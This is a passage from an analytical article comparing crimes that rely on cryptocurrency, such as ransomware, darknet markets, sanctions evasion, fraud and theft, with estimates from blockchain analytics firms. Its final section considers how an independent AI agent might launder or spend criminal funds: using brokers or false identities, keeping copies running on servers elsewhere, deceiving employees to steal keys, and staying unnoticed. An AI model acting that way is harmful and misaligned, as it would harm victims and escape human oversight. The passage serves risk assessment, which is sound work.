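| Stablecoin | Seconds or minutes | Turning it into ordinary money | An issuer freeze, and a permanent record |

Cryptocurrency may be easier to seize than money in banks. The UN study estimated that authorities seized around 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Tether alone froze $1.26 billion in 2025, equal to 0.8% of TRM Labs' $158 billion total for illicit receipts. The comparison is rough, because a freeze doesn't return the money and TRM Labs' total is a minimum. But it gives little support to the idea that criminals choose cryptocurrency because nobody can seize it. They may care more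 about speed and reaching people in other countries.

### Which crimes would shrink without it

Cryptocurrency's effect differs greatly between crimes, partly because some criminals had much better ways to collect money than others before it existed. The estimates of fraud and sanctions evasion are ranges because the two firms disagree.

| Crime | Receipts in cryptocurrency | Other ways to pay |
|---|---|---|
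| Ransomware | $814 million (2024) | Prepaid vouchers, premium-rate text messages |
| Darknet markets | About $2 billion (2024) | Cash, in person or by post |
| Sanctions evasion | $93–104 billion (2025), including ordinary trade | Front companies, foreign banks, barter, gold |
| Fraud | $14–35 billion (2025) | Bank transfers, gift cards, cheques |

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, is older than Bitcoin. A program from 1989 told victims to post $189 to an address in Panama, and later attackers asked for vouchers worth a few hundred dollars. These methods worked against home users but not for large sums. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* puts typical final payments in 2024 at $150,000 to $250,000, and one victim paid $75 million. A bank could stop a transfer of that size, and the same sum in $100 notes would weigh 750 kilograms. Cryptocurrency therefore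 probably made it practical to extort large companies. Of these four crimes, ransomware would probably shrink the most without cryptocurrency.

Other measures can also reduce ransomware. Ransom payments fell by 35% between 2023 and 2024, although cryptocurrency was as easy to use as before. Chainalysis credits police operations and victims' growing refusal to pay. Payments to LockBit, a leading ransomware gang, fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, after British and American police disrupted it.

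Darknet markets are websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods while hiding where buyers and sellers are. Foley and colleagues argue that cryptocurrency made this "black e-commerce" possible by combining the anonymity of cash with online payment. Their argument is convincing for the websites themselves, but it is less clear that people buy more drugs as a result, and they leave open whether the trade has only moved from the street. They cite an estimate that Americans spent about $100 billion on illegal drugs in 2010. Darknet markets received $2 billion worldwide in 2024, which is a small part of the trade even allowing for the Monero payments missing from that figure.

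Cryptocurrency mostly gives companies evading sanctions another way to make payments they were already trying to make. Russian importers need to pay foreign suppliers, and sanctions made many of those payments illegal. Ilan Shor, the sanctioned businessman behind the payment network A7, told President Putin that it had processed about $89 billion for Russian companies in ten months, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes*, though he had good reason to exaggerate. The ruble deposits backing the A7A5 token are at a sanctioned Russian bank, so the scheme still depends on a bank and a friendly government. If cryptocurrency disappeared, much of this trade would probably continue through middlemen in other countries, at a higher cost.

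Fraud is also much older than cryptocurrency, and the Treasury called it the largest driver of money laundering in a 2024 assessment. Some of the biggest types, such as false claims to health insurers, don't need cryptocurrency at all. Cryptocurrency helps most with investment scams against people in other countries, because the victim's bank can't recall the coins. But a victim who sends coins might otherwise have wired dollars, so the amount scammers receive in cryptocurrency doesn't show how much fraud is new. Estimates of that amount also vary with the method. TRM Labs counts about $35 billion for 2025, while Chainalysis found $14 billion on blockchains and estimated a final figure of $17 billion.

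A fifth crime, the theft of cryptocurrency, couldn't exist without it. TRM Labs counts $2.87 billion stolen in 2025. The 2026 Binance theft alone was more than twice that total.

### From human criminals to AI agents

Marino and Juels write that money launderers favour blockchains because they are hard to control, and that AI agents will presumably be drawn to them for similar reasons. But human criminals also had documents, helpers and safe places to live, which blockchains did not provide.

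Identity documents matter because ransomware gangs sent about 39% of their funds to centralized exchanges in 2024, and most large exchanges check identity. Criminals can also set up their own exchanges. TRM Labs describes two registered in the UK, with virtual offices and overlapping directors, that handled close to $1 billion for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An AI agent can't lawfully be a company director, so it would need a willing person or a false identity to do the same. Chainalysis reports that some services already use AI to get around identity checks, which may make this less of an obstacle.

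North Korean thieves increasingly turn stolen coins into ordinary money by passing them to Chinese brokers, who settle with them outside the blockchain. An AI agent could approach the same brokers, who might not care that their client was an AI. However, a broker who cheats North Korea risks losing a very large customer and perhaps facing retaliation. An agent would find it much harder to punish a broker who kept the money, unless it had more business to offer.

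Some criminals also live where foreign police can't reach them. In March 2025, an international police operation targeted the Russian exchange Garantex, whose channels were soon used to promote a successor called Grinex. An AI agent has no home country to protect it, and it can run in a country with weak enforcement only if somebody there keeps the computer on.

An agent would have some advantages because it could run thousands of addresses at once, react within seconds to a freeze elsewhere, and easily wait for years. It also couldn't be arrested, which could matter a lot because Chainalysis thinks ransomware gangs leave more of their money unspent for fear of the police. An agent could therefore spend sooner, and it might not need a broker if it only needed computing power. Police could still seize its server, but a copy might be running somewhere else.

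TRM Labs attributes 76% of the money stolen in 2025 to attacks on keys, wallets and the systems around them. These attacks took an average of $48.5 million each, compared with $6.7 million for attacks on flaws in code. Thieves often gain access to keys by deceiving employees, so an agent that is good at deception might steal more than one that is only good at reading smart contracts.

No group of human criminals closely resembles an independent AI agent. Sanctioned states are among the actors most thoroughly shut out of international banking, but they have territory, companies and banks of their own. A lone extortionist has far fewer resources, but can still open an account in a friend's name or meet a buyer in person. Published figures also omit criminals nobody noticed, including any who lived quietly on small sums, as a cautious agent might try to do. The human record is therefore better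 evidence about agents with human accomplices, or people who use agents to commit crimes, than about an agent acting alone.
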